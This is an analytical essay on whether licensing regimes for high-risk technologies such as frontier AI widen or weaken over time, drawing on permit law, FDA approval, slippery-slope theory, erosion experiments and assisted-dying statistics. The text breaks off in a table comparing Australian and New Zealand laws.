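# Do licensing regimes for high-risk technologies drift toward abuse, or can they be kept safe by design?

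## What a license is, and what it means for one to drift

A license is official permission, with conditions, to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license airlines, banks, power stations, drug makers and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, because banning these activities would lose their benefits and allowing them without restriction would expose the public to their dangers. Suppose a government forbids everyone to build AI systems above a certain level of ability, then licenses three companies to build them on condition that they test each system for dangerous skills, guard it against theft, report accidents and admit inspectors twice a year. In twenty years, those conditions may have held or grown stricter. It is also possible that thirty companies will have licenses, that inspectors will come every third year and announce their visits, and that the companies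 will write the tests themselves.

A permissive licensing regime allows a risky activity under stated safeguards instead of banning it. Critics expect the permission to widen and the safeguards to weaken over time, however the rules are drafted. Supporters reply that the failures on record come from particular mistakes, which lawmakers can correct. The case for a ban is stronger if the decay is unavoidable, because a license would then only delay the loss of safeguards. If poor drafting caused the failures, lawmakers can instead keep the license and write better rules.

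### How a license works

American federal law counts a permit as a form of license. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016) defines a permit as an agency's permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The agency gets its power from the legislature and may refuse permission, and a court can review its decision. Licensing is stricter than an exemption, which lets people act without asking, and less strict than a full prohibition, under which nobody can get permission.

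Permits range from "specific" to "general." With a specific permit, the activity stays forbidden until the agency approves the applicant's own case. With a general permit, the agency describes a class of activity once, and anyone who fits the description may go ahead unless the agency steps in. Some general permits require no application or notice below a certain threshold, which Biber and Ruhl treat as effectively an exemption. An agency can often move a program along this range by asking for a little less information each time, while the ban in the statute stays the same. So anyone looking for drift has to examine the agency's practice as well as the law. A few features, such as public participation and court review, are harder to change gradually because they tend to be either present or absent, and a judge may notice when an agency adds or removes one.

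In the strict version, the applicant submits a large file of evidence. The agency assesses it, negotiates terms with the applicant, hears from the public and issues an order. The license holder, which may be a company, laboratory or person, must then keep to the conditions and report to the agency, and inspectors check that it does. Many licenses expire and need renewal. Biber and Ruhl point out that renewal is usually much easier than a first application, because the information already exists and the organization has learned how to handle the process. They describe this as an advantage for established firms over newcomers, but it also matters for safety, because an agency that relies on the old file to renew a license may never check whether the danger has changed.

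The regulator backs all these steps with the threat of withdrawing the license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of European banks, which need a license to operate and can lose it under certain conditions. The threat depends on the regulator's willingness to carry it out, which may shrink as the license holder becomes harder to do without.

### Approval regulation

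Some licenses depend on experiments. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company develops a molecule and tests it on animals, then on volunteers without the disease to look for basic toxicity, and then on patients to learn whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA follows the human trials as they happen. The company compiles the results and its manufacturing data into a large dossier, which the FDA uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug.

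Many rules require testing or give the regulator a veto, but not both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not make permission depend on those results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. Because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, the company tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The regulator needs good data to decide, so it has a reason to police how companies produce that data. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so even a prosperous one wants to be in good standing with the regulator when it submits its next drug.

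The FDA loses much of this leverage once the drug is on sale, though it can still order further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies promised for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments five years later. Some of the other 59 may have been long trials that were still unfinished, rather than broken promises. Still, the contrast with the trials before approval is large, because a company that does not finish those cannot sell the drug.

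### Where a license could attach to AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anderljung and colleagues define these models as highly capable models that can be used for a wide range of tasks and could have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that only could have such abilities because dangerous abilities sometimes appear without warning, and a regulator who waited for proof would often act too late.

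A government could license the company, the training of a model, or its release. A license for the company would let the regulator judge its security and management as a whole. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from masses of data, using thousands of specialized chips. A license for release is the most like drug approval, because the regulator has a finished product to test, but it leaves the earlier stages uncovered. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a thief can copy a model that its developer never released. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies use new models internally and test them on small groups first, which blurs the line between building a model and releasing it. They also find precedents for control at the building stage. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate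 before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain highly dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

A regime can combine these options. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft as an example. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering it to customers. Alternatively, a single license could carry conditions for every stage, or a license for release could depend on how safely the company had trained the model. Each additional license gives the regulator another chance to refuse, but it also creates another set of rules that somebody may later relax.

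Licensing entered the American debate on AI in the spring of 2023. On May 16 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to take the license away where necessary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) proposed licensing or registration for both development and release above a threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses. In July Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the options. They would reserve licenses for the highest-risk AI, and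 they warned that a regulator short of expertise is open to regulatory capture, in which regulation gradually comes to serve the industry's interest instead of the public's. In September a framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office with Senator Josh Hawley called for an independent licensing body, with testing before release, incident reports, audits and strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. By May 2025, however, Altman was telling senators that a requirement for prior government approval would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. By late 2026 the US government was reviewing some models before release under a framework that Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described as voluntary. A Senate bill covered by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would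 make approval compulsory.

### Growth, widening, weakening and abuse

A rising number of licensed acts, a new category of permitted activity, a lapsed inspection and a fraud are different outcomes, and each can happen without the others. Critics of licensing often treat all four as evidence of the same thing. The three imaginary AI companies can serve as an example.

Suppose the companies train a total of four models in their first year and sixty in their tenth, while every model still goes through the original tests and the inspectors still come twice a year. This is growth in use. It may well raise the total risk, since sixty models offer more chances of an accident than four, but the terms of the license have not changed. Now suppose the number stays at four, but the regulator also lets the companies build models that act for days without human supervision, which the license used to exclude.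 All the tests and inspections remain, but the regime has widened, which means that a change in the rules, or in how officials read them, permits more activities, people or products than before.

Weakening means relaxing the safeguards, either in the rules or in their enforcement. For example, the same companies might still build the same four models a year, while inspectors come only every third year, or come on time but no longer open the files. Abuse means a license holder's breach of the conditions or an official's use of the licensing power for improper ends. It can happen without any change in the regime, as when a company hides a failed test from an inspector who is doing the job properly, or a minister withholds a license because the applicant's owner gives money to the opposition.

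Distinguishing these outcomes changes how we should weigh a piece of evidence. A report that licensed activity has tripled shows only growth. A scandal over a company that cheated shows abuse, and if an inspector caught the company, it is also some evidence that enforcement worked. One outcome may lead to another, as when growth leaves too few inspectors for the number of sites and visits become shorter, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

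A licensing regime drifts when it widens or weakens in small steps, to a point that its founders would have rejected. If a parliament openly debates a new category of activity and votes to admit it, the regime has widened in one large step, which is not drift. Small adjustments that stay within what the founders had in mind are ordinary administration. What the founders would have rejected is sometimes easy to establish, because they wrote a limit into the law or promised one in debate, and sometimes it is guesswork. Drift does not necessarily leave the public worse off, because the founders may have been wrong. If ten years of experience show that a safeguard never caught anything, dropping it could be sensible even though the founders would have objected.

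### Telling an inherent cause from a faulty design

A regime may drift because of an inherent dynamic, which would operate under any workable design, or because of a correctable design, a feature that caused the failure and can be changed to stop it. A design is workable only if it could be adopted in practice. An inspector at every desk would prevent most cheating, for example, but no government would pay for it. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of cause apart.

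If a failure recurs under different designs, its cause is probably something the designs share. Inspections might slacken, for example, both where the state employs the inspectors and where private auditors do the work. This only follows if the designs are really different. Countries copy each other's laws, so ten regimes with the same faulty clause amount to a single piece of evidence.

Changing a license's design can show whether the design caused a failure. In the case of the unfinished drug studies, a legislature could make approval lapse unless the company delivers the study by a fixed date. If companies then delivered, the fault would have been the missing deadline, not licensing itself. If they missed the date and the regulator kept extending it because patients had come to rely on the drug, the problem would go beyond the missing deadline.

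A repair should be judged by whether it lasts. Reforms tend to follow disasters, when regulators are alert and companies are on their best behavior, so a clean record in the first few years proves little. It is better to check after ten or twenty years, when the officials who remember the disaster have retired and the industry has learned what the new rule costs. If the repair has worn away by then, that suggests the new design never removed some underlying pressure. Some of these pressures may still be manageable if someone keeps renewing the defenses against them, but the comparison should then include the money and effort this takes.

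What would a ban, or no regulation, have produced instead? The comparison matters because any real license looks poor beside a perfect one. Bans also have exceptions and gaps in enforcement, and they can push an activity out of sight. Governments have also tried holding back from regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin recalled that the government had chosen to give online platforms breathing space when they were new, and said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer because the alternative never happened. The closest comparisons are with a similar country that chose differently, or with the same country before it passed the law.

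A failure is probably inherent in licensing if it appears under very different designs and returns after serious attempts to fix it. If it appears almost everywhere but stops for good wherever someone changes the rule that causes it, it is only a common mistake. If nobody has yet tried to fix it, its persistence is weak evidence that it can't be fixed.

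## How one permission can lead to the next

People who fear that a small permission will lead to a large one often call the danger a slippery slope, with assisted dying as the stock example. Their opponents tend to dismiss this as a fallacy, because a legislature that allows one thing can still refuse the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) tried to work out when the fear is reasonable. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes.

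The words "other people" matter in Volokh's definition because the danger is that later legislators, judges and voters may draw the line elsewhere. Someone who votes for a narrow license may easily tell it from a wide one, and may oppose the wide one for life, but a small swing group among those later decision-makers can be enough to move the line. The definition is also broader than drift, because it covers sudden changes as well as gradual ones.

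He concedes that slopes are unlikely if voters are well informed, hold settled opinions and always prefer a compromise to the far extreme, because B is then as unpopular after A as it was before. Each of his mechanisms depends on real politics failing to meet these conditions in some way.

### The mechanisms, applied to a license

One permission can make the next cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering police cameras on its street lamps. One voter in five wants no cameras. Another fifth would accept them if the police quickly recycled the tapes and did not use face recognition, and the remaining 60% want face recognition and permanent archives too. In each of the last two groups, 30% would vote no because of the price. A proposal for the full system would get 42% of the vote, while the modest system gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, the price no longer matters, and the full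 system gets 60% without anyone changing their mind about surveillance. Setting up a first license likewise means paying for inspectors, a testing laboratory and a body of procedure, so a second category of activity costs much less to add. A few years of competent administration also reassure voters who doubted the agency could do the job.

Some voters care less about what a law requires than about whether people obey it. Volokh's example is a voter who would rather keep marijuana legal but wants strict enforcement once there is a ban, because open defiance breeds contempt for law. He calls this an enforcement need. In a licensing regime, it could lead to tighter or looser control. If half the laboratories in a field operate without a license, the government can end the defiance by closing them or by broadening the license to cover them.

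A demand for equal treatment can make a compromise unstable. In another of Volokh's examples, a state considers school vouchers that parents can spend only at secular private schools. Some voters dislike vouchers but dislike discrimination against religious schools even more, so once the secular program exists, they vote to extend it. People can make the same complaint about a license, because it lets some people do what others may not. If the constitution forbids the distinction, a court can order the extension without any vote. Legal lines are also hard to maintain when every case requires a fresh expert judgment. The US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the justices found the test hard to apply.

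Laws also change attitudes. A person who knows nothing about a drug may reasonably take its illegality as evidence that it is dangerous, and could take a license as evidence that an activity is safe enough. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where few people have firm views, where they trust the legal system and where the subject looks technical. People can also forget the original limits of a permission. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialed, partly because callers know that the telephone company keeps such records. When Congress considered Internet tracking 22 years later, both sides argued from that decision, but the debate left out this reason and the fact that it did not apply to the Internet.

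People also favor whatever looks like the middle option. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the subjects preferred a mid-level camera to a cheap one, but when the choice included an expensive model, more than two and a half times as many chose the mid-level camera as the cheap one. Similarly, a wide license looks extreme when the alternatives are a ban and a narrow license, but moderate when they are a narrow license and no regulation. People may also credit a policy with good results it did not cause. This is a particular problem where accidents are rare. If a disaster happens once in fifty years on average, the first ten years will probably pass without one even if the safeguards do nothing.

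Small changes often pass because few people think them worth studying. Voters defer to whoever seems to know the subject, journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step, and anyone who objects looks petty. This favors a committed minority, and license holders, whose income depends on the technical rules, have good reason to follow every revision. These conditions would make it easy to cut paperwork gradually, as Biber and Ruhl describe in permit programs. Volokh called this mechanism plausible but "far from a certain one" in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, part of a later serialization of his article, because a law's opponents may be more stubborn than its supporters.

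Granting one permission can change who holds political power. If Congress legalized the sale of marijuana but not its advertising, it would create an industry with money, employees and friendly legislators, which could then lobby for the right to advertise. Licensing a high-risk technology similarly creates companies that can lobby to change the rules. These companies have a clear interest in lighter conditions and in permission to do more under the licenses they already have. They have much less interest in seeing more licenses issued, because a company with one of three licenses has little reason to welcome a fourth competitor.

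Volokh distinguishes a movement's real power from its momentum, which depends on how strong it looks. Legislators can only guess how much a lobby could hurt or help them, so they use its last fight as evidence. After the U.S. House passed a gun control bill in 1991, supporters expected further victories because the gun lobby no longer seemed invincible. An industry that wins its first license against strong opposition may find the next vote easier for the same reason. Volokh suggests a package in which each side wins something, so that neither gains a reputation for winning.

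### Slopes toward stricter rules

Most of Volokh's examples concern restrictions, such as whether gun registration leads to confiscation or whether limits on some speech lead to limits on more. In one calculation, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favor it by 75% to 25%, so the ban fails with 47.5% support. The legislature then requires costly safety classes, which discourage new buyers. Once gun owners have fallen to 40% of voters, the ban has 53% support, although neither group has changed its views.

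Licenses can also become stricter in the same way. Through registration, the government learns where the laboratories are, which makes them easier to inspect or shut down. An agency's staff have an interest in expanding their program, and people who are used to one safeguard may accept another more easily. Opponents who block a modest step A may also provoke a backlash that brings about B, as Volokh observes in a note to the full version of *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. Blocking a narrow license could have this effect if it angered enough people who wanted the technology.

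The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect licenses to become laxer. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why the pressures toward permission are stronger than those toward control. One possible reason is that license holders gain a great deal from each relaxation, while each member of the public bears only a little of the added risk. Whether that is enough probably varies by industry.

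### A vote in two steps

The pressure for equal treatment can produce an outcome that most voters oppose, even if every vote is fair and nobody changes their mind. Suppose a country that bans a technology is debating whether to license it. It can keep the ban (0), license a few companies for a few uses (A), or license many companies for many uses (B). The voters fall into three groups.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
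|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Narrow license (A) | Ban (0) | Wide license (B) |
| 30% | Wide license (B) | Narrow license (A) | Ban (0) |
| 40% | Ban (0) | Wide license (B) | Narrow license (A) |

The 40% want a ban, but if the technology is going to exist, they do not want a privileged few to control it. Political scientists call such a ranking multi-peaked because these voters prefer both extremes to the middle.

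A direct proposal to replace the ban with a wide license would fail, because only 30% of voters prefer the wide license to the ban. A narrow license beats the ban by 60% to 40%, with votes from that 30% and from another 30% who want only a narrow license. Some years later, someone proposes the wide license. The 30% who always wanted it vote yes, and so do the 40% who opposed the narrow license, because they resent the privileged few. The wide license wins by 70% to 30%, although 70% of voters would rather have kept the ban.

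The voters who wanted only a narrow license end up with the outcome they like least. If they had voted against A at the start, A would have received 30%, and they would have kept the ban, their second choice. Volokh advises people in their position to ask how much of the coalition against B will switch sides once A is law. Here, voters who make up 40 of the coalition's 70 percentage points switch.

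If preferences stayed the same, a vote to restore the ban would win by 70% to 30%. But by then companies have built plants and hired workers, and customers rely on the product. In Volokh's camera example, voters who opposed the cameras because of their cost see no point in removing them after the city has paid. Legislative procedure also makes change harder, since a second chamber can block a bill and an executive can refuse to sign it. Volokh represents these obstacles by requiring 55% for any change. If 16 of the 70 percentage points shift to the wide license because of investment and habit, repeal gets 54% and fails. Whoever controls the legislative calendar may also never allow the vote. Even if repeal succeeded, a narrow license would still beat the ban by 60% to 40%, and the sequence could start again.

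The result depends heavily on how the 40% who support the ban rank the two licenses. If they had ranked the narrow license second, the wide license would have received only 30% against it, and the narrow license would have been stable. For the wide license to win a simple majority, more than half of the ban's supporters must prefer it to the narrow one. A survey could show whether they do. The design of the license may affect their preference, because a license open to any company that passes a demanding test looks less like a privilege than one reserved for three named companies.

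In the example, 60% prefer a narrow license to a ban, but the narrow license may still be defeated because enough of them vote against it for fear that it will lead to the wide one. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. A credible limit on later widening can remove it, and so may help a narrow license pass. In *Slippery Slope June*, he describes constitutional limits as "regulation-enabling" for this reason.

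### Why later decision-makers may not stop

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman discuss three objections to slippery-slope arguments. One, the automaton objection, is that people can simply refuse to make a bad later decision, so warning about a slope seems to treat future legislators as machines. Rizzo and Whitman answer that earlier choices change the costs of later ones. When taxpayers cover other people's medical bills, for example, they have more reason to regulate how those people live. California began to require helmets for all motorcycle riders in 1992, partly to save public money, since fewer than half of hospitalized riders had private insurance. Accepting one argument also makes similar arguments harder to resist. Their main answer is that different people make different decisions, so someone who hears the warning today may have no say in the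 next one.

According to the imputation objection, a rational person would already count the future harm against the first step, so that step should not look attractive. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people are often short-sighted, and that warning them about later steps is useful because it draws attention to harm they have neglected. That harm may also fall on people other than the decision-maker. A judge who releases a sympathetic person from a harsh contract enjoys being kind, while everyone else can rely on contracts a little less. Early on, only a very compassionate judge will risk a reputation for ignoring precedent. Each exception makes the next less risky for a judge's reputation, so judges who would never have made the first exception eventually make later ones. A licensing official faces a similar temptation to make an exception when a small laboratory would otherwise have to close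 over one missed requirement.

The presentism objection is that there is no clear reason for today's judgment to overrule that of the people who will make the later decision, since they will presumably approve of it. Rizzo and Whitman reply that today's choice helps create the circumstances of the later one, and that a decision may be the best available in a bad situation that people could have avoided. They add that we may have reasonable views about which values we want our successors to hold. They admit that all decisions, including the decision to bind the future, rest on the values of the moment.

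The presentism objection seems the hardest of the three to answer for licensing. The founders may have been wrong, so it matters why later officials widen a license. They may do so because evidence has shown the activity to be safe, or because the country now depends on it and cannot easily refuse. The founders' objection still applies only in the second case.

Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish a slippery slope argument from the slide it predicts. If the argument persuades people to reject the first step, the slide never happens. The historical record therefore leaves out the slides that people avoided and the false alarms that stopped harmless reforms.

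### Stopping rules, burdens of proof and supermajorities

Rizzo and Whitman argue that slippery slopes are more likely when decision-makers disagree about a rule's purpose or when its terms are vague. A clear term can cause the same trouble if nobody can measure what it describes. The definition of frontier AI proposed by Anderljung and colleagues could have both problems. People may disagree about which risks count as severe, and even if they agree, they may be unable to tell which models could pose them. Officials who cannot measure a danger directly tend to compare each new case with the last one they allowed, as in the chains of medical device approvals.

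One remedy is an arbitrary stopping rule. Rizzo and Whitman use the example of a state that forbids the execution of murderers with an IQ of 70 or below. A court then only has to check the score, so it cannot extend the exemption by analogy from one case to the next. But advocates can attack the rule by asking why the limit is 70 rather than 69, and its defenders have no good answer. The limit is more likely to last if there is an independent reason for setting it there. A license limited to a fixed amount of computing power would face this kind of attack as soon as an applicant came in just above the limit.

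Burdens of proof deal more directly with the argument that two neighboring cases are too similar to treat differently. If the law presumes that a person with an IQ of 70 is disabled, a prosecutor has to prove otherwise, and arguing that 70 is hardly different from 71 does not help. The rule can also allow exceptions without changing. For example, the age of majority is eighteen, but a younger person can petition for emancipation, which relieves some of the pressure to lower the age. However, officials may treat each exception as a precedent. If an agency requires strong proof for the first exemption but grants the second because it is "similar to the last one", it loses most of the benefit.

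Lawmakers can also require a supermajority for changes. The US Constitution sets the voting age at eighteen, and even a majority would find it very hard to change that by a month. In the three-group example, requiring 75% for any widening would have stopped the wide license, which received 70%. But if the wide license had somehow passed, applying the same threshold to every change would have protected it from repeal. It would be better to require 75% to widen the license and a simple majority to tighten it. An ordinary statute could not guarantee this, because a later legislature could repeal the threshold along with the limit. Rizzo and Whitman identify another way around the threshold, which is for skillful advocates to argue that the existing words already permit what they want. If they succeed, the license widens without a vote.

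Each remedy is therefore only a partial barrier, as Rizzo and Whitman acknowledge. Combining them would at least force advocates of wider permissions to overcome several obstacles, and would make their attempts easier to notice.

### Experiments on gradual erosion

Much of this theory would hold even if everyone noticed every step, but the idea that small changes escape attention is a psychological claim that researchers can test. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked whether people who check others' work accept misconduct more readily when it grows slowly.

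They recruited 76 people, mostly students, and showed them photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants could reject the estimate and earn nothing, or sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10% and earn 4% of its value. One time in ten, the computer checked the estimate, and anyone who had signed for a false one lost $5. The researchers modeled these payments on the incentives of auditors, who profit from pleasing the clients they are supposed to check. The temptation was slight, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents.

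For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the rest, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups saw identical estimates over the last six rounds, but the gradual group approved them 52% of the time and the abrupt group 24%, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The abrupt group adapted too, with approval rising from 3% when the inflated estimate first appeared to 37% in the final round.

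A second study, with 74 people, found approval rates of 43% and 12% in the two rounds after the jump. The researchers then paid participants for accurate estimates of their own. The gradual group valued the jar's contents at an average of $11.14, and the abrupt group at $10.23. Slow change seemed to have altered what people believed, though by much less than the figures they had been approving were inflated.

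These results no longer deserve much weight. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In a February 2025 statement published by Many Co-Authors, a project that collects information on the data behind Gino's papers, he said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He also said that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he had never had the raw data. According to The Atlantic, a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies any wrongdoing.

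Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, examined people's own dishonesty in four studies that gave participants repeated chances to cheat. Participants threw away their worksheets, which seemed to destroy the evidence, but a hidden code let the researchers match each worksheet to the answers that person reported. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated at twice the rate found in the other conditions when the opportunities to cheat started small and grew. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for what they do. A small offense is easy to excuse, and people then apply the same excuse to a larger one. The effect was weaker when the researchers first got participants to focus on avoiding mistakes.

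Other experiments point the opposite way. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs reported four in which people were more likely to plunge suddenly into corruption than to reach it gradually. A plausible reason is that a single large offense requires only one excuse, while a gradual slide requires many. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) presented six experiments in which repeated transgressions turned into continuous cheating. Gradual change and unfair treatment made that transition more likely, while drawing people's attention to their own self-interest made it less likely. Gradual temptation probably increases some kinds of cheating, but the evidence does not show that it is the usual path to serious misconduct. A question closer to the problem of regulation is whether inspectors overlook slow decline in other people's conduct, but the best-known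 evidence on this has failed to replicate.

Even a solid laboratory result would be weak evidence of how often licenses drift. The participants were students who worked alone, for small sums, over a single session. An inspector has colleagues, a career and perhaps years of friendly contact with the company, all of which could strengthen the effect. But an agency also has defenses that the students lacked. It can write down the original standard and judge each year's results against it, rather than against the previous year's results, and it can send an inspector who has never seen the site. The experiments are most useful for suggesting safeguards like these, which an agency could then test in its own work.

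They also do not address most of Volokh's mechanisms. A company can lobby without anyone's perception changing, and the voters in the three-group example knew exactly what they were choosing. Evidence for those mechanisms has to come from the history of actual laws. Volokh says his analysis "cries out for empirical research", and he wants historians to study cases where a slide looked likely but never happened, as well as cases where it did.

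## Does permission widen? Assisted dying and embryo research

Volokh wanted historians to study real laws, and researchers have looked for drift in assisted dying longer than in any other permissive regime. Legally, assisted dying works much like a license, although it is not a technology and its dangers fall on one patient at a time. The criminal law forbids doctors to kill, and a court or parliament lifts the ban for doctors who meet certain conditions. These usually include a request from the patient, a serious illness, a second doctor's opinion and a report to the authorities. Dutch researchers have surveyed doctors about these deaths since 1990, and Belgium has kept a register of reported cases since it legalized the practice in 2002. People who study the same figures still disagree about whether there has been any drift, which makes assisted dying a useful test of how to measure it.

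In euthanasia, a doctor administers a lethal drug to the patient, while in assisted suicide the patient takes the drug themselves. Non-voluntary euthanasia means ending the life of someone who cannot ask for it, such as a newborn or a person with advanced dementia. Belgian officials review euthanasia only after the patient has died. The doctor then has four working days to send a form to a federal commission, which checks whether the doctor followed the law and can refer the case to a prosecutor.

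### How far the practice has grown

Belgian doctors reported 236 cases of euthanasia in 2003, the first full year of the law, and 3,423 in 2023. In the Netherlands, euthanasia accounted for 1.9% of all deaths in 1990, 4.4% in 2017 and 5.4% in 2023 (Hamarat and Wels, 2025, *Incidence of reported cases of euthanasia adjusted for demographic composition*). The Dutch comparison is rough because the 1990 figure comes from a survey of doctors and the 2023 figure from the 9,068 cases doctors reported.

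Some growth in cases would have happened even if nobody's behavior had changed, because euthanasia is most common among the old and their numbers have risen. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, tried to separate this effect from the rest. They used Poisson regression on all 33,647 reported cases to estimate annual growth, both in the number of cases and in the rate, which accounts for the number of people of each age, gender and language group. After further adjustments, the number rose by 7% a year and the rate by 5%. They attribute between a quarter and a third of the increase to demographic change. The rate rose by 10% a year until 2015 and by only 3% a year afterward. They explain this slowdown by the time patients and doctors needed to get used to the law.

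The estimate of a quarter to a third is uncertain because the model's trend does not match the growth in reported cases. Growth of 7% a year would multiply cases by about four in twenty years, but the reported total rose more than fourteenfold. In a separate analysis of 2014 to 2023, Hamarat and Wels found a rise of 6% a year, or 4% after weighting for demography. They attributed the difference to the population's makeup rather than to changes in it. In both analyses, most of the growth came from greater use among people of the same age. The federal commission reported 3,991 cases for 2024, 568 more than in 2023.

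The register contains only the cases that doctors report. Smets and colleagues surveyed Flemish doctors about deaths in 2007 and estimated that only about half of euthanasia cases had been reported to the commission. Fuller reporting could therefore account for part of the growth on the register, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In *International changes in end-of-life practices over time*, Chao, Boivin and colleagues (2016) pooled surveys in which doctors described their own practice between 1990 and 2010, and also found a rise in euthanasia at the patient's request.

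As total cases rise, the share involving the patients critics worry about most can also grow. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Trends in assisted dying among patients with psychiatric disorders and dementia*, counted 427 Belgian cases for psychiatric disorders and 310 for dementia through 2023, or 1.27% and 0.92% of the total. Dementia cases rose about 4% a year faster than cases for other illnesses, while psychiatric cases rose at roughly the same rate as the rest. Their earlier study had found psychiatric cases falling by about 5% a year relative to cancer cases. That decline disappeared when they compared psychiatric cases with all other illnesses and used a model better suited to small, scattered counts, so the earlier finding is weak evidence.

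The number of psychiatric cases also changed unevenly, rising from 3 in 2008 to 44 in 2014, falling to 21 in 2020 and rising again to 48 in 2023. Hamarat and Wels suggest that the dip may have followed the prosecution of three doctors over a psychiatric case, although a court acquitted them. If so, the prosecution restrained doctors more than any change in the rules did.

### Who has become eligible

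Belgium has changed its eligibility rules less than the growth in assisted deaths there might suggest. The 2002 law already covered mental suffering and illnesses that were not terminal, so psychiatric cases are not evidence that eligibility has widened. The main extension came in 2014, when parliament made minors eligible. A minor must be able to understand the decision, have an incurable physical condition that will soon be fatal, and have the parents' consent. Doctors had reported five such cases by the end of 2023.

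Doctors may also have come to read the law more broadly. Cases that cite several illnesses at once have risen by about 3% a year relative to cancer cases. Jones (2025), in *Slippery slopes down under*, a critical study of assisted dying laws, points out that the Belgian term for this category often covers common ailments of old age, such as arthritis and hearing loss. Doctors may be accepting milder combinations, or their patients may be older and sicker. The register doesn't show which, because it records the type of illness but not its severity.

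Canada widened its law much faster. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, Parliament legalized euthanasia and assisted suicide in 2016 for people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". A Quebec judge struck down that condition in 2019, and Parliament removed it in 2021. Parliament dropped a ten-day wait for people who were close to death, but required at least 90 days of assessment for those who were not. It approved access for people whose only condition is a mental illness, then repeatedly delayed it. A 2024 law set the start date at March 2027.

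According to Psychiatric Times' *Medical Aid in Dying and the Slippery Slope Argument*, every change to the Canadian law followed a legal challenge by someone whom the rules excluded. The challengers demanded equal treatment, as Volokh described, and could base that demand on the constitution. Whether the changes amount to drift depends on whether Parliament or the judges who ruled in 2015 founded the regime. Parliament required that a patient's death be foreseeable, then dropped the requirement in 2021 under pressure from a court. But the 2015 ruling had never required patients to be near death, so the 2021 law moved closer to what the judges had originally allowed.

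In the United States, where the Supreme Court declined in 1997 to recognize a right to assisted suicide, the laws went unchanged for much longer. Oregon's law took effect that year and was not amended for more than twenty years, and other states copied its safeguards. Between 2019 and 2024, seven states passed nine amendments. Jones counts eight that expanded access or weakened requirements, for example by shortening waiting periods or letting nurse practitioners take part. The ninth, in New Mexico, strengthened protection for doctors who object. The British campaign group Dignity in Dying's *Assisted dying slippery slope* claims "no widening of the law" anywhere that assisted dying is legal, which is wrong about Canada and Belgium and out of date about procedure in America. Still, every state with such a law has kept Oregon's two central limits. Patients must take the drug themselves, and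 doctors must expect them to die within six months.

Eight legislatures in Australia and New Zealand passed similar assisted dying laws within seven years. Jones compared the laws on 21 safeguards. The table shows three of those safeguards and the share of all deaths that came under each law in its first full year.

| Law passed | Death expected within | When a clinician may give the drug | Waiting period | Share of deaths in first year |
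|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2017 | 6 months (12 for neurodegenerative disease) | Only if the patient physically can't take it | 9 days | 0.3% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 6 months | Any patient may choose it | None | 0.9% |
| Western Australia, 2019 | 6 months (12) | If the doctor finds it more suitable | 9 days | 1.1% |
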